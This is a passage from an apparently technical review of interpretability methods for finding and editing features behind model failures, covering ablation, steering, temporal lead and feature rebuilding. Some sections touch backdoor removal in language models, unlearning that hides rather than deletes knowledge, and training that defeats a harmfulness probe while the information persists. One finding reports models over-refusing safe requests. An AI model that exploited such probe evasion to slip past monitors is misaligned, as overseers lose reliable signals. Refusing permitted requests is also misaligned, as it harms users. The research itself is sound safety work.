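Two features with nearly the same description can also have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the same word and promoted similar words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for the numerical codes that represent colours in web pages. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

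Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. They scored Claude by the average position of the correct feature, where 0 means always first and random guessing gives 0.5. With the texts that most activate each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. With the tokens each feature promotes and the features it feeds into, Claude scored 0.355. This is an improvement, but far from enough to replace the experiment, and ten groups is a small sample.

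### A control score for a self-driving model

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, combined several properties of a model's response to feature steering into one number. Their model takes a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, and picks one. An SAE on the model's last transformer block had 384 features, 340 of which were active in at least one test scene. They turned up each of these 340 features in three steps in the 64 scenes where it was most active, and measured six quantities, including braking, curvature and sideways displacement.

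The control score is the product of four numbers. Effect size is the average change at the largest dose, in standard deviations. Monotonicity measures how closely the order of the responses follows the order of the doses. Consistency is the share of scenes that respond in the same direction as the average and in a reasonably orderly way. Selectivity is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on the chosen quantity rather than the other five. For feature 137, the best for braking, the score is 0.715 × 0.941 × 1.000 × 0.715 = 0.481.

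Of the 340 active features, 254 scored above 0.01 and 68 above 0.1. The lower threshold is easy to pass, because a feature with perfectly orderly effects spread evenly over all six quantities would need to change each by only 0.06 standard deviations. Gagvani and colleagues give no scores for random directions, so it is unclear how many of those would also pass.

They also checked whether a feature's correlation with the car's behaviour in ordinary scenes predicts the effect of turning the feature up. Among 270 features, the two had the same sign 59.7% of the time for sideways displacement, 56.7% for braking and 40.3% for curvature, where guessing would give about 50%. They then edited the camera image, for example by changing green lights to red or adding stop signs, and noted which features responded. These responses were about as good a predictor, with the same sign as the effect of turning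 the feature up on braking in 61% of cases.

The steering experiments only turned features up, so they can't show whether the model needs feature 137 to brake. None of the features has a rescue score. The car also never drove along the edited path, so the edit could not change what the camera recorded next. On a real road, a small push repeated many times a second might have a much larger effect than these tests suggest.

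### Dose response and reversal

When a score multiplies several properties together, a reader can't see which of them is weak. Zhang measures six properties of an intervention separately:

- **Reachability:** how far the behaviour remains from its target, as a share of the requested change.
- **Signed reversal:** whether the opposite edit, made in a run that already shows the target behaviour, brings back the original behaviour.
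- **Dose response:** whether larger doses move the behaviour steadily further towards the target.
- **Feedback controllability:** whether a simple controller can hit a requested value by adjusting the dose after each measurement.
- **Off-target preservation:** how little the edit changes the output on unrelated prompts.
- **Held-out reuse:** whether the same edit, or the same location, works on new prompts.

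If the behaviour is a single number and the target is its normal value, the reachability measure equals the distance between the rescue score and 1. An edit that closes 150% of the gap and one that closes 50% both leave a distance of 0.5, so an overcorrection can't outrank an exact repair.

An orderly dose response does not guarantee reversal. In the earlier worked example, turning up P in a normal run raises *b* steadily from 0 to 1, but removing P from the abnormal run lowers it only to 0.8. Zhang measures reversal as the distance from the target behaviour divided by the distance from the original behaviour. The result here is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25; a value of 1 would mean that removing P had brought the behaviour halfway back. An experimenter who looked only at the dose response would conclude that P controls the behaviour in both directions.

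Zhang tested small sets of edits on four tasks: John-and-Mary sentences, multiple-choice questions, text sentiment, and refusals. How the edits controlled behaviour depended on the task and on how much information was available for choosing the directions. A steering result on one task is therefore limited evidence about another, even for the same method.

Increasing the strength of a single steering direction may change which behaviour it produces. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Since Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, ordinary SAE features may be much more predictable. But the result is a good reason to read the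 model's output at each strength rather than assume that a higher strength will only amplify the effect seen at a lower one.

### The case for steering instead of ablation

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant, role-played characters and characters in stories. They argue that ablating a feature is a poor way to find out what it does. An SAE often splits one representation across several features, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model can also pick up the same information at several tokens, so a behaviour that disappears at one position may come back from another. In a preliminary check, ablating single features rarely changed the behaviours that the researchers already associated with those features.

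Steering adds a signal, so other features with the same role don't cancel its effect. Steering a feature both up and down can also reveal connections that its usual activity would not suggest. For example, turning up some features made the model's prose more literary, and turning the same features down made role-played characters talk like the default assistant.

This is a good argument for using steering to learn what a feature can do, but it matters less for choosing which feature to remove. If other features take over after an ablation, removing that feature alone will not repair the behaviour, so a low rescue score is correct.

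Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice a feature's peak strength at every token, because effects of that size are easy to judge. They acknowledge that steering is off-distribution, so they interpret only the direction and consistency of an effect, not how it grows with steering strength.

As a control, they steered with random directions to see how much a large push can do by itself. They kept a feature only if a language-model judge found the same effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs, in at least two of six groups of outputs. Random directions of similar size passed this test 72% of the time at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. But most of those that passed had no clear effect across the groups, and none brought out the assistant, whereas some of the real features did. A visible, repeatable effect from strong steering is therefore weak evidence that a feature is special,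 and a specific effect that random directions never produce is much better evidence.

A carefully chosen steering direction sometimes works no better than a random one. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt) in 16 language models. A direction built from the questions in Anthropic's backdoor-detection probe worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a check for side effects needs to include free text.

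### Repair without diagnosis

Useful steering directions can also come from single neurons, without an SAE. In their November 2026 post for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap steered open-weight models with the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, and these vectors steered about as well as trained methods. They describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the model adds the vector in an amount that depends on the context. An experimenter who steers with the vector bypasses that gate. A change in behaviour then shows that the vector can affect the behaviour, but the neuron may not have been firing when the model misbehaved.

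A feature can move a behaviour strongly without having caused it. Suppose a self-driving model runs red lights because it fails to detect them. Turning up its main braking feature would probably stop the car, but nothing is wrong with that feature, so it would not help an engineer find the fault. That may not matter to someone who only wants the car to stop, but they would still have to prevent it from stopping at green lights. A repair that bypasses the cause needs some other signal for when to act. Zavattari and colleagues, for example, used two probes to restrict their edit to needless questions.

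Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, often got stuck repeating itself on mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recently improved its results by editing its weights directly. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the current activations. Astra had built the direction from short artificial texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than building it from Qwen's own attempts at the problems.

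If the aim is repair, the fairest way to compare features is to set the same limit on harm in normal runs for each, find the largest dose within that limit, and measure how close *b* comes to normal in the abnormal runs at that dose. OpenAI's 10% limit on incoherent answers is a simple version of this. A feature that does well in this comparison but has a rescue score near zero may still be a good intervention target, but it gives little information about what went wrong.

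## Temporal lead: features that change before the behaviour does

Unlike ablation and steering, temporal lead concerns when a feature changes. A long lead leaves time to act. A feature that changes early may be the origin of the fault, since a cause must come before its effect, but features can also change early without causing anything. Measuring the lead also takes some care.

### Measuring lead

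For feature *i* in one abnormal run, the lead is

$$L_i = t_{\text{onset}} - t_i$$

where $t_{\text{onset}}$ is the step at which the behaviour begins and $t_i$ is the step at which the feature leaves its normal range. The behaviour may begin at step 50 in one run and step 200 in another, so the experimenter sets the clock to zero at each run's onset before comparing runs.

The normal range should come from normal runs at the same stage of the task. Otherwise a feature that only tracks elapsed time can look like a warning, because successful runs often end early and most late steps come from failed runs. A drop below the range also counts as a departure, so temporal lead can reveal a protective feature that has become inactive, which zero-ablation misses.

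The onset can be hard to date. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In their simulator, a run counted as a failure only when time ran out at step 520, though the robot might have been stuck long before that. They therefore restored saved states from each failed run and let the robot try again four times from each one. They defined the point of no return as the earliest tested state from which all four attempts failed, as did all attempts from later states. This is still an estimate, since attempts that start late may fail only because little time is left.

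Dating the onset too late can make a consequence look like a warning. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) aligns records from failing graphics processors on the time of the incident. The biggest changes before the incident were often in the host computer's processor load or memory use. Some of these changes may have occurred because the graphics processor had already failed and its job was shutting down.

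The measured lead also depends on the alarm threshold. Rogers and colleagues trained a predictor on OpenVLA's SAE features, averaged over the previous 40 steps. The predictor raised an alarm when the predicted probability of failure reached this threshold at two checks in a row.

| Threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median lead of those alarms |
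|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The same predictor has a lead of 190 steps or 70, depending on how many false alarms we accept. A fair comparison of two features would set their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate. The median lead also covers only the failures caught in time. At the strictest threshold, two-thirds of the failures had no useful warning.

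Noise is a bigger problem when ranking thousands of single features. Suppose a feature carries no information and leaves its normal range by chance at one step in twenty. Its first departure comes at step 20 on average, so if the behaviour begins at step 100, the feature appears to lead by about 80 steps. A ranking by first departure would put many such features near the top. Requiring two departures in a row would raise the average wait to 420 steps if the steps were independent, but activations at neighbouring steps are usually similar. It is safer to apply the same rule to normal runs and count how often it fires.

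Sampling and smoothing also shift the dates. An experimenter who records a feature every ten steps can't date its change more precisely than that. If a feature suddenly jumps, its average over the previous 40 steps takes 20 steps to get halfway to the new level, so a smoothed feature will seem to change later than an unsmoothed one. Rogers and colleagues dated rises in single features by comparing the median activity in the 15 steps after each moment with the median in the 15 steps before it. This locates a jump well in a recording, but it could not work as a live alarm because it uses future steps.

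*Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (2026) has a similar limitation. It defines the onset of instability in a failing computer as the moment when the number of unstable measurements exceeds both five and 35% of its peak in that run, and that peak is known only after the run ends.

A simple test of lead is to end the measurement window earlier and check whether the signal remains. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) applies this test to Wikipedia discussions that end in a personal attack. The variance of its main measure, which concerns emotional meaning, distinguished these discussions in the five turns just before the attack (*p* = 0.001). When the window was moved back by one turn, the result was much weaker (*p* = 0.028) and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The variance of toxicity,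 by contrast, was unusually low when the window ended two or three turns before the attack, but not when it ended just before.

### Early signals that are not causes

An early signal and a later failure can have a common cause. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 on 300 John-and-Mary sentences. When the object being given was "the keys", the model gave the wrong name 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the other objects. The feature that best separated failures from successes was labelled "cryptographic keys". It became active before the model answered, so its timing alone would make it a plausible cause of the failures.

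The researchers then ablated the feature at every token in the 45 sentences about keys, and the number of correct answers fell from three to two. Using the other sentences as the normal runs, the rescue score is about −0.03. The feature had been active in all 45 sentences, 42 failures and 3 successes, so it seems to have detected the word whether or not the model failed, and the word apparently caused both the feature's activation and the failures.

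Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave other explanations open. Several features may share the effect, or the damage may happen before layer 8, where they made the edit. When they generated new sentences from four other random seeds, the problem with "keys" remained, but a different feature ranked first each time.

A feature can also detect a process without influencing it, as E does in the earlier worked example, or respond to a failure that is already under way. In the OpenVLA study, 29 of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active ended in failure. The researchers watched the recordings and found that when the feature was highly active, the robot was standing almost still near the object it was supposed to move. The robot is therefore already stuck when the feature is active, even though the official failure comes later, at step 520. Rogers and colleagues describe such features as markers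 of failure rather than causes.

Reversing time helps check whether a feature changes before the behaviour does. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that some SAE features in a robot model are associated with the robot's future states, but that running the sequence backwards hardly weakens the association. A feature that tracks something slow-changing, such as the stage of the task, would give the same result. The association therefore doesn't show that the feature changes first, let alone that it affects what the robot does.

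Inferring causes from the order of events requires further assumptions. *SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) presents a method for finding causes in sequences such as a car's fault codes. The method assumes that causes come before effects and that there are no hidden common causes. The second assumption is hard to make for SAE features, because the SAE error term may contain something that drives both the feature and the behaviour. An ablation avoids this problem by changing the feature while leaving its causes alone.

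### Order in the text and order in the layers

In a transformer, "earlier" can refer to the text or to the layers. Within a prompt, a feature can affect only higher layers, at its own token or later ones. A layer 20 feature on the third token therefore can't affect a layer 5 feature on the tenth, even though it comes earlier in the text. During generation, a layer 20 feature can affect lower layers indirectly by influencing which token the model writes, because that token then enters the network at the bottom as new input.

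A study of web agents, language models that operate websites, shows how the two orders can differ. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a task, a description of a web page and a list of available actions. Of the agent's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were hallucinated, meaning they were not on the list, such as typing into a search box the page did not have.

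The researchers trained linear probes to predict these hallucinations at three positions in the text and at each of the model's 28 layers. At the end of the prompt, before the agent had produced any output, a probe at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.80. The signal was much stronger, even at layer 0, at the point where the agent was about to name a page element. The earliest signal in the text therefore comes at the end of the prompt, but the signal in the lowest layer comes at the later position. Presumably layer 0 carries a signal there because the agent has by then written a sentence about its plan and chosen a type of action, and that text is part of the network's input.

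Aghzal and colleagues interpret the early signal to mean that the model is already committed to the hallucination. It could also mean that the probe detects pages on which hallucination is likely, before the model has committed to anything. Either way, the outcome could still be changed at the later position, where steering along a probe's direction in layer 17 corrected 85% of the hallucinations and turned 7% of the valid actions into hallucinations.

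Both the probes and the steering became much less effective when the researchers changed the action list from JSON to numbered markdown, so this direction was not a general "hallucination" signal. Successful steering also did not identify which parts of the model were responsible. Scaling sets of attention heads and MLP layers corrected at most 8.9% of the hallucinations, and the researchers found no features in an existing SAE that were clearly connected to the hallucinations.

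### From warning to prevention

Even an accurate warning may not help prevent a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent will fail. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

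On HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, none of the four versions of this system improved any of the three agents. In the best case, the Qwen-3-8B agent's score fell from 57.0% to 54.7% and the GLM-4.7 agent's score stayed the same. The MiniMax-M2.1 agent's score fell from 64.0% to 38.5%.

The explanation is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

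$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed about 89% of the time, and intervention did help a little. On the full set of tasks, the best version raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

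Nearly all the harm came from interventions at steps 0 and 1, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Undoing a single action at step 0 often made the agent abandon a correct answer and start a needless search, which triggered further interventions. Ranking warnings by lead alone is therefore risky, because the earliest warnings prompt intervention at these steps. Waiting reduced the harm but did not remove it. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded in 53% of runs with intervention only after step 5, compared with 51% with the critic at its usual threshold and 57% with no intervention.

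Better prediction would not have helped much either. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would raise success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the agent. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 6.7 to 11.0 points.

The critic reads the agent's transcript, not its activations, and a retry is a cruder intervention than a feature edit, so these figures may not carry over to features. The formula does carry over. For the web agent, *r* is 0.85 and *d* is 0.07, so steering helps whenever more than about 8% of actions are hallucinations. At the study's overall rate of 32.6%, steering every action would leave about 9.6% hallucinated. The web agent's early probe was a worse predictor than the critic, but the steering was a much better intervention. (A valid action here is only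 one that appears on the list, so it may still be useless for the task.)

### Features that respond to change

Features that change at important moments are easier to find than features that change before them. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses the path of a robot's arm to find recurring events such as grasping and releasing. It then scores each feature by whether its activity briefly peaks, steps up or steps down within five timesteps before or after an event. The score measures alignment with the event rather than lead, since a feature that changes two timesteps after a grasp scores about as high as one that changes two timesteps before it.

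The researchers compared this ranking with two that ignore change, one based on average activity near events and one on average activity throughout the task. They zeroed the top few features from each ranking, one at a time, in OpenVLA and in a second robot model, π0.5. The table shows the average change in success rate in percentage points, with a range where they tested four layers.

| Part of the model | Changes at events | Active near events | Active throughout | Random features |
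|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, vision and language part | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, movement part | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

Timing was clearly informative in OpenVLA, where features that changed at events mattered far more than those that were merely active. Timing made little difference in π0.5. Hardly any single feature mattered in the part of that model that handles images and language, while removing almost any highly ranked feature from the part that produces movements stopped the robot from succeeding.

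All these figures measure loss of success, not rescue. The ranking can also miss features useful for control. When the researchers multiplied the strength of one randomly chosen π0.5 feature by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 trials.

Evidence from a forecasting model also links change detection to large ablation effects, though less directly. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained SAEs on Chronos-T5-Large, which predicts how a series of numbers will continue, and labelled features by what they responded to in artificial data. In encoder block 11, near the middle of the encoder, about half of the labelled features responded to sudden upward shifts. The same block had the largest ablation effects. Removing a single feature there raised CRPS, a standard error score for probabilistic forecasts, by as much as 38.61, compared with at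 most 26.32 in block 5 and 11.65 in block 23.

Mishra's results connect change detection to ablation effects only at the level of whole layers. Block 23 had slightly more upward-shift features than block 11 (1,097 against 1,024), but Mishra does not say what the most damaging feature responded to. A feature that detects a shift in the data responds after the shift has happened, so detecting a shift is different from anticipating one. The largest effects were not in the earliest layer tested, so coming earlier in the layer order did not make features more important.

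Mishra's ablation method probably inflated the effects too. As described, it replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, without adding back the SAE error term. That would explain why all 392 ablations made the forecasts worse, and why, in a larger test on block 23, removing any of 200 features raised the forecast error by almost the same amount (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03). It can't explain the largest effects in block 11, where the median increase was only 1.26.

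### Comparing all three criteria

No published study seems to score the same features by rescue, controllability and temporal lead. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* comes closest, since it compares discovery rankings with the effects of steering and ablation, but it doesn't measure timing.

The OpenVLA simulator would suit such a study because an experimenter can restart a failing run from any saved state. From the same state, they could ablate a feature in one run, steer it up or down in others, and compare the results with how early the feature had changed. Repeating this from progressively later states would show when each repair stops working. A robot with one feature removed might still recover after the point of no return, because that point applies to the unedited model.

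## When the behaviour survives the ablation or comes back

Removing a feature may leave the behaviour in place, whichever criterion was used to select it. One reason is redundancy, as with the earlier pair P and Q, which rescue far more together than separately. Another is compensation, where another part of the network contributes more once the feature is gone.

Suppose Q is inactive while P is active and switches on, at 0.8, only when P is missing. The single rescue scores are the same as before (0.2 for P and 0 for Q), but Q is now inactive in the abnormal run, so a shortlist based on activity would probably leave it out. An experimenter could find Q by ablating P and looking for features that become more active. A gradient doesn't help, because it describes the effect of a small change in P, and Q switches on only after a large one.

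The score for a pair shows how much the single scores miss:

$$I_{ij} = R_{ij} - R_i - R_j$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the rescue score from ablating features *i* and *j* together. For P and Q, *I* is 1 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.8, and a positive value like this suggests that the features back each other up. If the behaviour needs both features at once, removing either closes the whole gap, so each scores 1 on its own and is easy to find from that score. The pair also scores 1, so *I* is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

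### Facts spread over many neurons

Factual recall in language models seems to be quite redundant. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The model recalls the fact through several paths, and the neurons on them generally represent related concepts, so the fact is still readable. But the effect of removing one neuron is a poor measure of how much that neuron normally contributes.

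Some neurons also contribute to more than one fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. Deleting the neuron to change one answer would also remove some of the model's support for the other.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), by contrast, found that suppressing a single MLP neuron could make a model lose facts about one person or place in particular. The neuron was chosen because it responded most consistently where the entity's name appeared, across many templated prompts. Activating it at a placeholder token was often enough to bring such facts back, whereas activating the wrong neuron was less effective. The trends were strongest in base Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in other model families.

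The two findings may be compatible, since a neuron that identifies the entity could come before the separate paths to facts about it. But they make it hard to predict whether a behaviour depends on one unit or many.

### Ablating features in groups

Testing every pair of features could help, but *n* features form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A shortlist of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, and OpenAI's dictionary of 2.1 million features has about 2.2 trillion. Pairwise tests would also not be enough if three features were interchangeable, because the behaviour would survive the removal of any two.

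Group ablation removes the whole shortlist at once. If that closes little of the gap, something outside the shortlist is probably sustaining the behaviour, perhaps in the SAE error term. If it closes most of the gap, the experimenter can put the features back one at a time, removing a feature again only if the fault returns. In the worked example, E can be put back, but putting back either P or Q makes the fault return. This takes 1,000 further tests instead of 499,500, and it works for any number of interchangeable features.

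The result can depend on the order in which features are restored, though. If a behaviour needs two features at once, restoring the first won't bring it back, so only the second will appear responsible. Ablating a large group is also a large edit, so it needs control sets of matching size and a check for damage in normal runs.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) measured how much pair tests improve predictions of intervention effects. It used an artificial network with a known structure that included critical units, redundant pairs and complementary pairs. A learning program intervened on the units, recorded the effects, and predicted the effects of interventions it had not tried. Over 30 repeats, increasing the number of pair tests from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the rank correlation with the true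 effects from 0.629 to 0.883.

Removing units one at a time was enough to find the critical ones. The pair tests helped mainly with redundancy, and the program did not reliably identify complementary pairs. A rule for choosing informative pairs worked no better than choosing at random. A few dozen random pair tests may therefore be a worthwhile check on a short list of candidates, although a network with built-in pairs is an easier case than a language model.

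### Matching features that never fire

A behaviour can also survive because the ablation removed nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures how often this happens in a small network whose true features are known. The network compressed 32 features into 8 numbers and learned to represent 22 of those features well. SAEs with 128 features were trained on the 8 numbers, and a true feature counted as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some SAE direction was at least 0.90. The causal test switched on one true feature at a time, zeroed the matching SAE feature, and measured the change in the network's output.

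A good SAE, with four features active per input, recovered all 22 true features. But two of the matching SAE features (9%) never fired on 500 inputs that contained the true feature. In a deliberately poor SAE, with 13 features active per input, 17 of the 22 closest matches (77%) never fired.

The 77% figure can mislead because it counts the closest match for every true feature, however bad, and this SAE recovered only about 11% of the true features by the 0.90 standard. When the experimenter retrained everything with stricter control of numerical rounding, the poor SAE recovered 18 true features, and 3 of those matches (17%) never fired. In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 matches never fired, as before.

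The silent matches in the good SAE were nearly perfect geometrically, with cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The network had placed true features 1 and 8 in opposite directions on the same axis, much like the earlier example of two features sharing a single number. The SAE learned only one direction for this axis, and SAE strengths can't be negative, so the SAE feature fired whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8 alone. Ablating the SAE feature removed feature 1 and left feature 8 untouched. Pushing in the opposite direction raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A better SAE would not fix this, since it would only learn the shared axis more precisely.

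The experimenter also audited a published SAE for GPT-2. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching feature, even with the standard lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven features never fired. Seven features are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the toy results come from one training run per SAE. Still, it is an easy precaution to record how often each candidate fires in the abnormal runs and report it next to the rescue score, because a score of zero is weak evidence about a concept if its SAE feature was never on.

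### Hidden or deleted

Training a network to stop outputting a feature can leave the feature in place. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built 100 small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, with features A and B in opposite directions on the same axis. They froze the encoder, the first half of each network, and trained the second half to keep its B output small. Afterwards this output was almost always zero and barely distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it (AUROC 0.505).

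Each output in these networks is a weighted sum of the four hidden numbers plus a constant, called the bias, with negative totals replaced by zero. Training had pushed B's total below zero, so the output no longer showed differences between inputs. Restoring B's bias alone to its earlier value raised the AUROC to 0.815. The recovery was partial, as the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, with about 1% false alarms.

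Samanta and colleagues also replaced each negative total with its absolute value. This made the output much larger, but the AUROC was 0.159 because the output now responded more strongly to A than to B. The larger output could be mistaken for recovery, so a test of whether a behaviour can return needs cases in which it should not appear. A small output can also be misleading. In networks with a smoother output function, suppression cut the typical size of the B output from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC was still 0.851.

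The outcome was different when the encoder could change too. The researchers took 30 networks with B already suppressed, unfroze the encoder, and trained three copies of each for another 5,000 steps. The table shows the length of B's direction in the encoder and how well two kinds of probe could detect B from the hidden numbers.

| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe AUROC | Flexible probe AUROC |
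|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, B sometimes present | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, B never present | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated B's direction, although the training objective did not include B's output at all. In this experiment B is independent of the other features, so anything it adds to the shared space is noise for the other outputs. If *v* is B's direction in the encoder and σ² is the variance of B's strength, the error on the other outputs is

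$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,v^{\top} H v$$

where *n* is the number of outputs and *H* measures how much each direction disturbs the other outputs. This holds if the rest of the network stays fixed. Training then shrinks the parts of *v* that cause a disturbance and leaves alone any part that doesn't.

After that, the flexible probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.718, so the linear probe's failure did not prove that B was gone. The remaining signal was fragile, since a small amount of noise reduced the flexible probe's AUROC to 0.506.

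These are tiny networks, but Shone and Dunlap also examined public language models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that a suppressed behaviour can return even while the selected features stay suppressed.

### Training after the edit

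An ablation at run time is an extra step in the program that runs the model, so the behaviour can return as soon as someone removes that step. Even with the step in place, further training may bring the behaviour back.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a November 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, explain why with a two-layer linear network. An encoder *W* turns the input into activations, a fixed projection *P* removes the direction that carries an unwanted feature, and a final layer *w* makes a prediction from the rest. During further training, the encoder weights for the unwanted feature change at the rate

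$$\frac{dW_u}{dt} = -(Pw)\,E[\delta\,x_u]$$

where $x_u$ is the feature's value in the input and δ is the prediction error. If the feature was useful for the task, removing it leaves errors that correlate with it, so the average on the right is not zero and the feature starts to return at the first training step. The old copy stays frozen along the removed direction. The new one grows along *Pw*, which the final layer already uses. In one simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and the activation in that direction rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

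To illustrate the speed, suppose that *Pw* has length one, the inputs are independent with variance one, and the learning rate is 0.01. If nothing else changed, each step would restore 1% of the influence still missing, and half of the lost influence would return after 69 steps.

The experimenter could keep finding and removing each new copy. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small residual network, with one random seed. When they left 20 or more steps between removals, the network rebuilt a copy that a linear probe could detect. This copy shared its direction with useful features, so removing it damaged them too. Accuracy fell to about 50%, although 65.2% was possible without the unwanted feature.

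When removals were ten steps or fewer apart, a linear probe found almost no trace of the unwanted feature, but accuracy stayed at 80% after a new removal because the network was still using the feature. The network had learned to store roughly the product of the unwanted feature and a useful one. The average activation was then the same whether the unwanted feature was positive or negative, so a linear probe could not detect it. A nonlinear probe could still recover it almost perfectly.

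These dynamics are a good reason to stop training soon after an edit. A linear copy then has less time to grow, and the nonlinear code develops slowly at first because the network also has to learn to decode it. Stopping early can't completely prevent rebuilding, since the linear copy starts growing immediately.

But further training doesn't always restore a feature. If the feature is useless for the new training task, then according to the formula, training doesn't push the network to rebuild it. In the networks of Samanta and colleagues, where B only interfered with the other outputs, training gradually removed it. We therefore expect more training on bad medical advice to rebuild an ablated persona feature, but not training on good advice.

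### Turning a rescue score into a lasting change

A neuron is easy to remove permanently by setting its output weights to zero. This has exactly the same effect as zero-ablating it at every token, so the rescue score still applies. An SAE feature has no weights of its own in the model. The SAE's encoder computes its activation, so reproducing the ablation exactly requires running the SAE alongside the model.

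A substitute that takes less compute is to edit the model's weights so that no layer can write along the feature's direction. But this removes everything that shares the direction, whether or not the feature is active. When Samanta and colleagues removed B's direction in 30 of their networks, the error on A rose from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Such an edit needs its own rescue score and check for side effects.

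Fine-tuning differs even more from the ablation, and the result depends on how training uses the feature. Fel and colleagues compared two ways of training Mistral and Llama models with a harmfulness reading taken from a model's activations. One method penalised the reading in the activations of the model being trained, so training could lower it by changing the activations as well as the answers. The other took the reading from a frozen copy of the original model and used it as a reward, which the model being trained could improve only by writing different answers.

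On a benchmark of harmful requests, the reward reduced the harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models, while the penalty reduced it to 0.16 and 0.19. The penalty also lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on Mistral it was 0.30, so the probe tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes scored at least 0.83, so the information was still present in a different form. After 50 updates with the reward, the original probe's AUROC was at least 0.84. However, the rewarded models refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for the penalised models.

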